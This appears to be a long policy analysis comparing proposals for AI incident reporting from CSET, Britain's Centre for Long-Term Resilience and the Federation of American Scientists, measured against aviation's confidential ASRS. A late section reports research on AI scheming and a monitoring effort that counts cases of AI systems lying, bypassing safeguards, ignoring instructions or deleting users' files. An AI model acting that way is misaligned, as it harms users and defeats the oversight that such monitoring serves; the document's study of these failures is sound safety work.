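The second main comparison is from road safety. Between 2016 and 2021, NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving these systems or more fully automated ones, and it then recorded 522 crashes. Dixon and Frase date that total to the period from July 2021 to May 2023. But the two NHTSA summaries they cite came out in June 2022, so the period must have been less than a year. The shorter period strengthens their case, because it means the reports came in about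 twice as fast as they thought.

The two counts still measure different things. The 42 were crashes that the agency chose to investigate, and its staff could handle only so many. The 522 were crashes that companies reported, and they covered a wider range of technology. More cars also had such systems by then. The figures show that an order can quickly give a regulator information it lacked, but not that a voluntary scheme had failed, because the brief describes no such scheme for these crashes before 2021.

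Dixon and Frase suggest that organisations report little under voluntary schemes because they lack an incentive. ASRS is a counterexample, a voluntary scheme that receives roughly 126,000 reports a year. The FAA's waiver gives people an incentive to report without requiring them to, but CSET did not consider whether a similar incentive could work for AI.

The best kind of reporting also depends on what the data is for. The federal health agency warns that its voluntary database is not a representative sample and cannot show how common a problem is. Dixon and Frase quote this as a failing, but NASA and the FAA attach much the same warning to ASRS, which was meant to help people learn from errors rather than count them. CSET is right that a government needs compulsory reports with common definitions to find out whether AI-related injuries are rising. But a few candid accounts may be more useful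 than a complete count for understanding why operators keep misreading a warning.

### What the form asks for

To draw up the form, Dixon and Frase compared 12 databases and documents on AI harms and risks, and seven reporting systems from other sectors. They wanted officials in any field to be able to use it without much training. The form has nine parts.

| Part of the form | What the reporter records |
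|---|---|
| Type of event | Whether harm occurred (an incident) or nearly occurred (a near miss) |
| Type of harm | Physical, environmental, economic or financial, reputational, public interest, human rights, psychological |
| Mechanism of harm | Technical factors, such as a malfunction; other factors, such as misuse or weak governance |
| Severity | How acute the harm was; how long it lasted; how often it happened; how many people it reached; whether it fell unequally; whether anyone can put it right; whether people could challenge the system or opt out |
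| Technical information | System card, model card and a datasheet on the training data |
| Context | Purpose, sector, dates, place, reporter (where relevant), and existing safeguards and policies |
| People and organisations | The provider, operator and deployer; those affected, and whether they were users |
| Response | What the organisation did afterwards |
| Ethical impact | An assessment using a UNESCO tool or the OECD's AI principles |

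The brief gives the example of Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition disproportionately flagged women and Black, Latino and Asian shoppers as likely shoplifters. The company would mark this as an incident with at least three types of harm: to people's fundamental rights, mental state and finances. It would describe any bias in the software separately from any failure by staff to check the matches. Under severity, it would have to say whether shoppers could contest a match. It would list the shoppers as non-users because the shop operated the system.

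A company may not know all of this when it first reports, and Dixon and Frase accept that some answers will have to wait for an investigation. They also put off deciding how to combine the seven severity factors. Cybersecurity engineers can give a software flaw a single score from zero to ten, but a regulator using CSET's form would have seven separate answers and no rule for deciding which incidents are "significant" enough for the board.

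The technical section is an improvement on news reports. A model card is a short document that explains what a model is for and how its makers trained and tested it, and a system card does something similar for the whole product. But these documents describe the system in general and don't include the inputs and outputs from the day it failed, which Ezell and colleagues list among the things an investigator would need. The flight recorder proposed in 2024 could have supplied this data, but it is not among the 2025 recommendations, which are to publish the reporting formats and set up the investigation board.

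Standard categories make reports easier to count but can hide new kinds of incident. Frase and Dixon had illustrated this with American banking law. Banks had to file a highly structured form for any transaction above $10,000, and criminals learned to move money in ways that did not trigger it. A later form, the Suspicious Activity Report, let banks describe in their own words whatever looked wrong. The data were messier but much better at revealing new kinds of crime.

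CSET would let each regulator decide the balance between tick-boxes and free text on the AI form. A pilot can fill in NASA's form alone, but few engineers could complete CSET's alone because they would need to supply datasheets and an ethical assessment. A company's compliance staff would therefore probably write most of the reports. In the voluntary channel, the same questions would be optional. Members of the public would get a shorter form about the system and what happened.

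### Why near misses would be compulsory and hazards voluntary

Dixon and Frase separate near misses from hazards so that the law can treat them differently. Their example of a near miss is a self-driving car that fails to stop at a stop sign but hits nothing because no other car is at the junction. They would require companies to report near misses because these events give early warning of new risks and can show which conditions prevented harm.

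Under CSET's definitions, releasing an untested AI system to the public would be a hazard. CSET considered voluntary reporting more suitable for hazards, since developers could use the information to add safeguards before anything went wrong. It also feared that a reporting system open to every issue and risk would receive more reports than it could handle.

These are good reasons to collect near misses, but they do not show that reporting them should be compulsory. If a company hides an accident, the injured person can still complain, but if an employee catches a dangerous error in time, perhaps only a few colleagues know, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the company had broken the reporting rule. Reynard also expected compulsory reporting to produce superficial answers, which would matter especially for near misses because the useful part of the report is the explanation of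 how somebody prevented the harm.

Hospitals often divide reports between mandatory and voluntary systems the other way. In Japan, according to *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting*, staff report near misses and adverse events to voluntary systems in their hospitals. Most of these cases are minor and carry little risk of a lawsuit. The mandatory national system handles only deaths. CSET cited the low number of reports to the Joint Commission's scheme as evidence against voluntary reporting, but that scheme did not accept near misses.

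Volume is also a problem for near misses. The 2025 brief notes that they often make up most reports in healthcare. Its definition of a near miss, read literally, would include every dangerous answer a chatbot's filter blocks, and a large service might block thousands a day. A workable rule would need a threshold, perhaps requiring reports only of failures that got past at least one safeguard.

The line between a near miss and a hazard is also unclear before release. Suppose engineers discover during testing that a medical model recommends fatal doses, and they fix it. The definition of a near miss covers development, so the company could call this a near miss because its engineers intercepted the harm. It could equally call it a hazard, an unsafe condition that it need not report. The appendix adds to the confusion because it treats events that "can plausibly lead to" harm as reportable,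 and that phrase is close to the OECD's wording for hazards.

Mandatory reporting does not cover some of the gravest concerns about advanced AI. The appendix excludes "hypothetical" risks, among which it lists easier access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer whose tests showed that a model could help someone make such a weapon might therefore not have to report anything until someone tried to make one.

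### The part of aviation that CSET borrowed

The 2024 brief describes ASRS in two sentences, as a voluntary system that emphasises human performance and takes reports from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and others. It does not mention that NASA runs the system, that reports are confidential or that reporters can avoid a penalty. Dixon and Frase drew their transport lessons from the NTSB and NHTSA. They admired how these agencies collect facts, find causes and turn the findings into safety measures.

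ASRS is also missing from the seven outside systems that the 2025 form draws on. Two are NTSB systems, one for aircraft accidents and one for transport accidents generally. Three are from healthcare and two from cybersecurity. CSET borrowed from the transport and healthcare systems both the question about which safeguards were in place when an incident occurred and the idea of recording near misses, called "close calls" in transport.

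The omission was reasonable for the mandatory channel. A serious AI failure with identifiable victims resembles a crash more than a pilot's private admission, and investigators with access to logs may learn more than the people involved could tell them. The omission does more harm to the voluntary channel. *Advancing Patient Safety Through State Reporting Systems*, published by the federal patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet, explains that state hospital schemes may have two goals, holding hospitals to account and spreading lessons. ASRS separates these by having NASA spread the lessons and leaving enforcement to the FAA. CSET would pursue both through one framework, with no rule to stop a candid voluntary report from being used as evidence against the person who wrote it.

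### Who must report, how soon and on what terms

The law would apply to "relevant AI actors" who experience "covered incidents". Dixon and Frase left the definitions of both terms to a later assessment that would consider the type and scale of harm. They cite UNESCO's definition of an AI actor, which covers companies, universities, individual programmers and end users. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that there was still no consensus on what an AI "incident" was as of July 2025.

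Both briefs ask for "timely" reports without setting a deadline, though the first lists several deadlines from other fields. American federal agencies have one hour to notify the government of a cyber incident, banks have 36 hours and credit unions 72. Frase and Dixon had earlier suggested that deadlines could depend on severity. After a death, a company might send basic details quickly and add an analysis of the cause later. They also thought a law could cover every incident in a sensitive field such as policing, and exclude trivial ones such as a robot vacuum cleaner stuck on the stairs.

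On anonymity, the 2025 brief says only that the form may or may not record the reporter's name, and that some schemes let people withhold it. It does not recommend either an anonymous system or a confidential one like NASA's. The earlier explainer did propose different levels of access, with summaries for the public and detailed analyses for regulators and auditors. That would limit who sees a report, but a regulator could still act on it.

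Neither brief proposes immunity for companies or individuals, or protection from retaliation by employers, although Frase and Dixon had listed industry's fear of repercussions among the drawbacks of mandatory reporting. A government could add these protections without changing the rest of the design. For example, it could punish companies that fail to report but bar regulators from using voluntary reports in enforcement, as the FAA does with reports to NASA.

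In CSET's October 2025 report, Hoffmann used cases from the AI Incident Database to sort the ways AI causes harm into six mechanisms. Three are intentional: building a system to do harm, misusing one, and attacking one. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which happens when a system works as intended in a setting it does not suit. For instance, Starbucks used software that matched shifts to expected customers, which left staff with unpredictable hours and incomes. The 2025 form would put such harm under "other factors", alongside misuse and weak governance. The report neither revised the form nor cited the earlier briefs, but its categories would make that part of the form more useful.

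Hoffmann called a mandatory reporting regime a priority, and her data support the demand for technical details better than the hospital figures do. In 48 of a random sample of 200 incidents, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary AI system or built one to do harm, because news reports did not contain enough about the systems. The two cases need different remedies. A mandate would help where a legitimate developer had the records, but much less with an app that makes fake nude images of real people, because its owner is unlikely to file a report. The authorities would still depend on victims and journalists in such cases.

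She also found that many of the harms came from single-purpose systems, and that a model's capabilities were only weakly linked to the risk of harm. A database built on news reports cannot show how common each kind of harm is, but this one contains enough cases like the Arkansas algorithm to show that a reporting duty limited to developers of the most powerful models would miss serious harm.

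## Centre for Long-Term Resilience: an incident function inside the UK government

CSET's briefs left open who should receive reports about AI products that no agency regulates. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank concerned with extreme risks, proposed giving that job to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry in charge of AI policy. Tommy Shaffer Shane, a policy manager at the Centre, made the proposal in June 2024, shortly before a general election. Shaffer Shane's paper *AI incident reporting* called the lack of an effective reporting system a concerning gap in the government's plans for regulating AI. Fifteen months later the Centre asked for something quite different, a legal duty on AI companies, and by 2026 it was collecting incidents itself.

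### Failures that belong to no regulator

Britain has no single AI regulator. Each existing regulator deals with AI in its own field, which the government calls a "context-based approach". According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the main regulators told a House of Commons committee that they were well placed to do this.

This works well enough for a product with one purpose. Software that looks for tumours in X-rays is a medical device, so its failures clearly concern the medical devices regulator. A foundation model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is harder to assign to one regulator because other firms adapt it for many uses. Suppose a recruiter, a letting agent and a lender all use a model, and an update makes it slightly more likely to rate people with foreign names as unreliable. Each firm might get a handful of complaints. Any regulator that heard about them could reasonably treat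 them as one firm's problem, and it would be nobody's job to notice that all three firms used the same model.

Shaffer Shane accepted that some regulators would collect some incident reports, but thought they were unlikely to pick up the new kinds of harm that the most advanced AI could cause. He listed four kinds of incident of which DSIT had no central, up-to-date picture:

- Failures of highly capable foundation models, such as discrimination, or AI agents that pursue the wrong goals.
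- Failures of the government's own AI, which might wrongly stop someone's benefits, contribute to a miscarriage of justice or give a student the wrong exam mark.
- Misuse, for example when somebody detects a user working on a disinformation campaign or a biological weapon.
- Harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, whose users trust them and tell them a great deal. In 2023 an AI system encouraged a Belgian man to end his own life.

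Different people hold the information in each case. If a department's software stops the wrong person's benefits, the government already has the evidence. If a user asks a model for help with a weapon, the company that runs the model may be the only one that can see the request. A family may be the first to learn what a companion chatbot has been telling someone. A ministry would need several channels to hear about all of these incidents. The 2024 proposal is much more specific about the government's own systems than about the rest.

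### The figure of 10,000 incidents

The paper opens by claiming that news outlets have recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems since 2014. The number comes from an OECD database, according to Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the database uses a commercial service called Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor then searches these groups for AI incidents and hazards.

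The database therefore counts events in the news, not reports from companies, regulators or victims. It also draws on international news, so the total does not show how many incidents happened in Britain. Since the monitor tracks hazards as well as incidents, some of the 10,000 may have caused no harm.

One entry can also cover many events. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry in the monitor, about a news story that covered more than 300 separate cases. The AI Incident Database, which also depends mainly on the press, held only about 750 incidents in 2024, less than a tenth of the OECD's total. A gap that large is hard to explain unless the two collections have very different rules for what news to include and how to group it.

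The figure of 10,000 shows that AI failures often make the news. It is weak evidence that the government was missing anything, because officials could have read the same news reports. Shaffer Shane's better argument is about failures that journalists never hear about, or hear about too late. He wanted the government to learn of new harms through an established reporting process rather than from the news.

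### Which British model?

Shaffer Shane gave three purposes for a reporting system. It would let the government monitor how AI causes harm in practice and correct its regulation accordingly. It would help officials coordinate a fast response to a major incident, then investigate the root causes and pass the lessons to other sectors. It would also provide early warning of larger harms, which the AI Safety Institute (the government's model-testing body) and DSIT's Central AI Risk Function could use in their risk assessments.

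He called incident reporting a proven safety mechanism, citing aviation and medicine. But British aviation divides these purposes between several organisations. The Civil Aviation Authority, the industry's regulator, runs the occurrence reporting process, which is the closest equivalent to monitoring. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) investigates the causes of accidents and serious incidents. According to AAIB's *Air accident monthly bulletin June 2024* (2024), its investigators may visit the scene, interview witnesses, examine wreckage and analyse recorded data before publishing a report.

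Britain's counterpart to ASRS is CHIRP, a charity that takes voluntary, confidential reports from people in aviation and shipping. CHIRP's *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024) describes it as a way for individuals to raise safety concerns without colleagues, managers or the regulator learning who they are.

Press coverage of the Centre's paper cited the AAIB. The paper's executive summary refers to aviation only in general terms and does not mention the AAIB, CHIRP or ASRS. It also does not propose confidentiality or immunity for people who report incidents.

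The AAIB is a sensible model for the second purpose, working out why a serious failure happened, but a poor one for early warning. Accident investigators start with a known event, whereas early warning often depends on someone volunteering information that few others have noticed. An engineer who sees a model behave strangely in a test, and whose managers would rather ignore it, needs a reporting channel like CHIRP, and none of the three steps in the summary would give her one.

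Aviation's record supports a group of institutions that keep confidential reports from the regulator and leave accidents to separate investigators. The Centre proposed to begin with one ministry doing most of these jobs, so calling the mechanism "proven" slightly overstates the evidence.

### Three steps for the department

The summary recommends that DSIT take three steps immediately.

| Step | Who would report | Who would receive the reports | What the summary leaves open |
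|---|---|---|---|
| Set up reporting of failures in the government's own AI | Public bodies that use the systems | A government body, and possibly the public | Which body; what counts as an incident; any deadline |
| Ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps are | Nobody yet | DSIT would commission the work | Who would have to take part in a reporting system, and what would persuade them |
| Build capacity to monitor, investigate and respond, perhaps with a pilot database | Depends on the most urgent gap; later, perhaps all UK regulators | DSIT | Whether companies must report; whether individuals may; what investigators could demand |

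Shaffer Shane described the first step as easy, and it probably is, because ministers can tell their own departments to report incidents without waiting for Parliament. He suggested extending the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use. The existing records would already give each tool's name and purpose, so a department could attach a failure report to the right system.

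An incident report would still need different information from a transparency record, which describes how a tool normally works. It has to cover what happened on a particular day, whom it affected, what the system produced and what the staff did with it. A department can also report only the failures it notices, and the Arkansas agency overlooked the errors in its home-care algorithm until a lawsuit. Unless British departments treated complaints and successful appeals as possible signs of an AI failure, they could comply fully with the new standard and still miss a similar case.

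Publication is a harder problem. Shaffer Shane thought the government might share these reports with the public for transparency and accountability. People who have lost a benefit because of bad software have a strong claim to know about it. But civil servants who expect their accounts to be published will choose their words carefully, and NASA's method of removing names would not help much. An anonymous account of a landing could come from any of many airlines, but if only one department pays a particular benefit, readers will know which department made the mistake.

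In the second step, DSIT would find out which gaps matter most, who would need to take part in a reporting system and what incentives would make it work. The government had already decided to carry out its own gap analysis, which the Commons committee welcomed, to see whether regulators needed new powers. Shaffer Shane wanted to know which incidents are reported to nobody, and a regulator with ample powers could still never hear of an incident. Regulators may not be the best people to ask, since each knows its own sector and he worried about failures that fall between sectors. His plan to consult outside experts as well would help.

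A first paper can understandably leave incentives for later, but they were the part of ASRS that took the most effort to get right.

The third step would put a team in DSIT's "central function", its unit for coordinating AI regulation across government. The team might start a pilot database for the most urgent gap and eventually collect reports from every UK regulator. It would be the default recipient that CSET's design lacked. It could also compare the complaints about the recruiter, the letting agent and the lender, if each regulator had recorded which model was involved.

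Finding the cause would be harder. An AAIB investigator can examine the wreckage, but a DSIT official would need logs and technical records from a company that may well be American. Without a law requiring the company to hand them over, the official could only ask. DSIT is also responsible for helping the technology industry grow, so it is less detached from that industry than NASA is from the airlines.

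Ekaterina Almasque, a partner at the venture capital firm OpenOcean, told Computing that the Centre's proposal made sense because investors want certainty and stability. Another press article, *AI incident reporting shortcomings leave regulatory safety hole*, reported the objection that AI governance should be split by industry, not centralised. A medical regulator understands a missed diagnosis better than a general AI office would, but the Centre's plan would keep the sector regulators and add a central place to collect their reports. The objection is stronger against the investigating role, which would need experts in every field where people use AI.

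### September 2025: a legal duty on companies

On 30 September 2025, during the Labour Party's annual conference, the Centre published a report on AI emergencies, again by Shaffer Shane, by then its director of AI policy. It made 34 proposals that the Centre hoped to see in the government's long-delayed AI bill, according to TIME's newsletter. One would require AI companies to report serious AI security incidents to the government. Others would let ministers compel companies to hand over information and restrict public access to their models in an emergency.

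The report's new model was biological security. Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, which summarises the report for the law firm Burges Salmon, lists four objectives: anticipating threats, preventing them, preparing for an emergency and responding to one. The report called existing safeguards, which rely heavily on companies' voluntary commitments, "imperfect and fragile". It also cited the COVID-19 pandemic to argue that governments should prepare for unlikely events with very large effects.

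The duty would fill the largest gap in the 2024 plan. A company that discovered someone had used its model to attack a power grid would have to tell the government, and officials could get the technical records they needed. This matters especially because Britain has few large AI developers of its own, and the power to cut off access there would give foreign companies a reason to cooperate.

But the duty covers much less than the four kinds of incident in the 2024 paper. TIME's examples of an AI emergency are a terrorist attack and the disruption of critical infrastructure. The same newsletter describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT what he could use instead of table salt. It suggested sodium bromide. Over the next three months he developed fatigue, red spots on his skin and difficulty walking, and doctors eventually diagnosed bromism, a form of poisoning. His case closely fits the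 gap that Shaffer Shane described in 2024, because a general-purpose product caused a medical injury and its maker, OpenAI, said it was not intended for treating any health condition. The case is very unlikely to count as a security incident. A benefits department's faulty algorithm would not count either, unless the government had also taken the first step of the earlier plan.

In 2024 the reports were meant to help the government improve its regulation of AI. By 2025 Shaffer Shane was planning for the possibility that the UK would not regulate the models at all. He told TIME that emergency preparedness meant accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed" than one would ideally want. The government would then need the reports to learn of problems early enough to act, perhaps within hours.

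This moves the proposal further from ASRS, because a company that filed a report would be alerting the people who could order it to withdraw its product. In an emergency the recipient needs that power, and a body like NASA, which could not intervene, would be useless. But it gives the company a reason to wait whenever it is unsure how serious an event is. Parliament would need to define "serious" tightly and make failing to report worse for the company than filing an unnecessary report. Near misses would be the least likely to be reported, because a company that had stopped an attack in time could easily persuade itself that no incident had occurred. Since the duty would fall on the company, an employee who disagreed with that judgement would still have no protected channel.

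Parliament had passed no such bill as of early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 44 UK provisions on AI governance, of which only two were on serious incident reporting.

### Looking for incidents without waiting for reports

In February 2026 the Centre presented a prototype called the Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for cases of AI systems acting against their users' wishes. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains the reasoning for this kind of search. It focuses on scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems. Researchers mostly study scheming in artificial tests, and a model that schemes in a test may not do so in ordinary use. Existing incident monitoring was not effective at finding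 real cases, so the three authors developed a method that uses open-source intelligence, information that anyone can obtain legally.

The government's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) funds the Observatory. In 2024, Shaffer Shane wanted the institute to be one of the bodies that received early warnings. The Observatory now gives it a source of such warnings that doesn't require a new law or cooperation from AI companies.

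The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 in the year so far, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). If the 1,600 covers January to July, the months from January to May averaged roughly 230 each, so June was unusually quiet and July was only about a third above the earlier average. Some of that rise could come from more people using AI agents, or from more of them posting about what went wrong.

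Even a perfect search of public material would miss incidents that developers don't disclose, a gap Shaffer Shane complained of in 2024. If an agent deletes a customer's files and the customer writes about it online, the Observatory can find the incident, but it can't find out that the developer's staff saw the same behaviour a month earlier and kept it to themselves.

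## Federation of American Scientists: a voluntary reporting hub at NIST

The British proposals gave engineers no way to report a problem that their employer had decided to keep quiet. In June 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, published *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that Congress set up an AI Incident Reporting Hub that companies, employees, researchers and members of the public could use voluntarily. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards and does not regulate, would probably run it. The plan is much closer to ASRS than CSET's design is. *Message Incoming* names ASRS as a model and compares NIST's position to NASA's.

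All four worked for an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. Robusto (2024) announced in *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists' AI Legislation Policy Sprint* that their memo was one of 15 the Federation chose after a call for ideas. The Federation had earlier recommended an incident database at the Department of Homeland Security, according to Virtualization Review's *Scientists Seek Government Database to Track Harm from Rising 'AI Incidents'* (2023). Another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation (2024), asked Congress in April 2024 to have NIST's new AI Safety Institute run the incident database, along with a database of weaknesses in AI systems.

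### What people could report

Croxton and colleagues thought that existing databases contained only a small fraction of AI incidents because those databases relied on the media. They also worried that the databases would last only as long as their backers supported them. A hub set up by law would be harder to close, though Congress would still have to fund it.

The hub would collect incidents and hazards as the OECD defines them, including near misses. It would also take reports of dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. CSET's form excluded that risk as hypothetical, but a developer could report such a capability to the hub as soon as it found one in testing.

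Such a wide scope could bring in more reports than the staff could handle. Users often find ways to get around chatbots' safety rules, and many of these methods could plausibly lead to harm. NASA manages its own volume partly by listing a few kinds of event that analysts always code in full. Croxton and colleagues proposed no such list and expected NIST to develop categories from the reports. That is sensible while nobody knows which failures matter most, but it would leave the first analysts with little guidance.

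The form would ask whether the incident arose by itself or from deliberate misuse, and what harm it had caused or could cause. It would accept as much information as people wanted to give but require as little as possible, so that companies would not fear leaking sensitive details. An engineer could complete it alone, but would struggle to do so with CSET's nine-part form. However, the engineer could also leave out the model version or the prompt that triggered the failure, both of which are needed to reproduce it. Hub staff could follow up "credible threat reports", whereas NASA's analysts may telephone about any unclear report, even a minor one. Hub staff would need to be able to do the same, because a form that requires so little will produce many unclear reports.

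Contributors might also get earlier or fuller access to the hub's data if they let other contributors see redacted, anonymous versions of their reports.

### Confidentiality, whistleblower protection and immunity

Suppose a company sells software that scores rental applicants, and an engineer there finds that it gives Black and Hispanic applicants unfairly low scores. If she reports this to the hub, confidentiality keeps her name from her employer. If the company identifies her anyway and fires her for reporting, whistleblower protection gives her a legal claim. Neither protection helps the company, which may have broken housing discrimination law. Only immunity would help it, by limiting how the government could use the report or what penalty it could impose.

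| What a reporter might fear | ASRS | The hub as proposed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Others learn who reported | NASA returns the reporter's details and destroys the original | Reporters may choose to be known only to staff |
| The employer retaliates | No protection | A legal ban on retaliation, for employees who report credible threats |
| A regulator uses the report as evidence | The FAA may not, except for crimes and accidents | No bar; staff may share reports with enforcement agencies |
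| A regulator punishes the underlying act | The FAA waives some penalties, under set conditions | No waiver |
| Someone sues | No protection | No protection |

The hub's confidentiality is weaker than NASA's, because NASA does not keep reporters' names. Croxton and colleagues did not ask the hub to destroy its records. Doing so would be difficult because they also proposed rewarding reporters with access to data, and staff would need some record of who had earned it. A court could demand any record the hub still had, so an engineer thinking of reporting her employer would want to know how long it would keep her name.

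The hub would do more than ASRS to protect employees from retaliation. Croxton and colleagues wrote amid reports that OpenAI was neglecting safety and using restrictive agreements to keep employees from speaking out. They suggested copying SB 1047, a California bill that would have barred employers from preventing or punishing disclosures to the government. Their protection would cover employees who report "credible threats". Congress would have to define that phrase broadly, because an engineer who has seen something odd in a test often cannot know whether an official will find it credible.

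Croxton and colleagues proposed no immunity. They wrote that staff might share incidents with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. They added only that "steps should be taken to minimize retribution" against organisations that came forward voluntarily. They did not describe these steps, and NIST could not take them alone because it has no authority over what those agencies prosecute.

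ASRS also sends some reports to the Justice Department, but pilots can find out beforehand which ones. NASA also tells people not to submit reports of accidents or crimes. The hub's staff would share incidents "as relevant with interested offices", so a company could not predict who would read its reports.

Copying the FAA's terms exactly would leave much of this problem unsolved. ASRS can exclude accidents from its protection because other agencies already collect reports of them. The hub would invite reports of incidents in which AI had already hurt people, which are the ones most likely to lead to a prosecution or a lawsuit, so it would need to protect reporters more broadly than the FAA protects pilots.

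Congress had already written such a protection for cybersecurity. Under a 2022 law on cyberattacks, a federal, state, local or tribal government may not use information obtained solely from a company's report to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it, unless the regulator has agreed to accept the same report in place of its own. Federal law also keeps the reports, and any documents created only to prepare them, out of evidence in court. An agency that learns of the attack in some other way can still act, much as the FAA can still pursue a pilot on radar evidence.

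Croxton and colleagues used this law's budget to estimate the hub's cost, but they did not include its protections in their proposal. They could have, because they were asking Congress for a new law, which could have bound regulators. A private database like Shrishak's would have to rely on regulators' voluntary cooperation.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving immunity out. Rejected tenants have a claim against a company whose software discriminated against them, and they should not lose it because the company reported the problem. A company might also report a fault just before the authorities discovered it, to escape a penalty. These are good objections to waiving penalties, but they are weaker against a rule like the one in the cyber law, which would leave the tenants and the Justice Department free to build a case from other evidence.

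### Would a company use it?

According to Croxton and colleagues, a company that reported incidents would build public trust, win favour with enforcement agencies and make the whole industry safer. They thought confidentiality would make reporting more appealing still. But it would undercut the first two benefits, because the public would not hear about the report and an enforcement agency could favour the company for reporting only if someone revealed that it had.

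The tenant-screening company's lawyer would probably advise against reporting. Robusto later cited a real case in which such a company, accused of discrimination by applicants, agreed to pay more than $2 million and change its system. Reporting a similar fault could give the Justice Department evidence before any applicant had complained, while a company that quietly corrected its software might never pay anything. Croxton and colleagues opened their memo by asking whether an AI company would "quietly patch it up before release", and under their terms this company would have little reason to report the fault instead.

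Pilots have a more definite offer. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* notes that they often file specifically to become eligible for the FAA's waiver.

The hub might still put pressure on companies through their employees. Croxton and colleagues wanted leniency for organisations that disclosed an incident themselves, "in contrast to whistleblower cases", so a company that expected one of its engineers to report an incident would have a reason to report it first. This could work well only if the company knew what leniency it would receive. It could also encourage managers to watch their engineers more closely.

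Companies have less to fear from reporting a dangerous capability than from reporting discrimination. A developer whose unreleased model turns out to be good at designing pathogens has probably broken no law and may want the government's help judging how serious the problem is. The hub might therefore receive more reports about weapons risks than about discrimination, although Croxton and colleagues wanted it to cover both.

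At a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) against designing voluntary exchanges that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. The hub would not create such a duty, but a company that sent it a report might worry that it had given officials proof of what it knew and when. At the same workshop, Turri (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University, suggested in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* that the government run a mandatory repository of reports that officials could investigate, and that engineers and whistleblowers have a de-identified channel. The hub would combine companies' disclosures and employees' private accounts in one system, even though companies need protection from the government and employees need it mainly from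 companies.

### NIST in NASA's place

Croxton and colleagues chose NIST partly for its experience. It runs the National Vulnerability Database, where its experts analyse publicly listed software flaws, and President Biden had given it a large role in guidance on testing AI. Croxton's group also considered CISA, the cybersecurity agency inside Homeland Security, but saw no reason to believe it could deal with algorithmic discrimination or chemical and biological weapons.

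The proposal compared NIST to NASA because NIST does not enforce rules and gets on well with the industry. The first point was sound in 2024, when NIST could not fine a developer or take a product off the market. Developers who reported incidents to NIST would therefore not be reporting to an agency that could punish them.

But NASA's neutrality also depends on the FAA. The FAA can impose most of the penalties a pilot fears, so it could remove much of that fear with one promise. An AI company might face the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department, a financial regulator or a state attorney general, depending on what its product did. NIST would need a promise from each of them, or a law that bound them all.

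Good relations with industry can also work against a reporting system. A company may well prefer to report to officials it knows, but those ties may put off an engineer who wants to report the company. NASA does not let ASRS analysts, researchers or managers hold continuing jobs with the FAA, airlines or similar organisations. The hub would need a rule like this, and it might also have to keep its analysts out of NIST's joint projects with AI companies.

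Croxton and colleagues estimated that the hub would cost $10–25 million a year. They took the lower figure from the initial funding of NIST's AI Safety Institute and derived the upper one from the 2024 budget for the cyber-incident law, which was $73.9 million. They did not show the calculation, but they noted that the cyber scheme is mandatory and requires the government to write rules, which is presumably why they allowed only about a third as much. Neither figure is based on the number of reports the hub might receive or the analysts it would need. NASA's processing contract costs about $3 million a year, but its analysts deal with one industry. A hub that covered bias, computer security and biological weapons would need a much wider range of experts.

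### The version of January 2025

In January 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation addressed a shorter version of the proposal, Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, to the Trump administration and the new Congress. Robusto kept the voluntary hub, the OECD definitions, the easy-to-complete form and the choice of NIST. He still named ASRS as a model, but instead of comparing NIST with NASA, he described it as a non-regulatory agency whose AI safety consortium had nearly 300 members.

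The shorter text also leaves out the cost, the offer of data access and the passage about the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. A company might find it more reassuring as a result, but the omissions would not change the law. Staff could still pass a report to prosecutors unless Congress forbade it. Robusto wanted the law to contain "strict cybersecurity and confidentiality guarantees". These could prevent such referrals if Congress wrote them to bind other agencies as well as the hub's own staff, but not if they covered only leaks and hacking.

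In arguing for employee protections, Robusto no longer mentioned SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed in September 2024. He referred instead to a "right to warn", a phrase from a June 2024 open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. He also added nonconsensual sexual images made with AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Policy Recommendations*, which announced the memo, added the theft of models.

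Robusto treated the AI Incident Database as an inspiration, whereas the 2024 memo had mostly listed the database's limits. He called both ASRS and the National Vulnerability Database "voluntary and confidential" systems, but that description fits ASRS much better, since NIST's vulnerability database exists to tell the public about flaws. He also backed two bills on AI incidents.

The group published the memo alongside another that asked Congress to give NIST the full $47.7 million it had requested for AI research, standards and testing in 2025. By the earlier estimate, the hub would have cost between a fifth and a half of that amount. In December 2025 Basu listed the Federation among the supporters of a national incident database, which still did not exist.

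### NIST as a tester of frontier models

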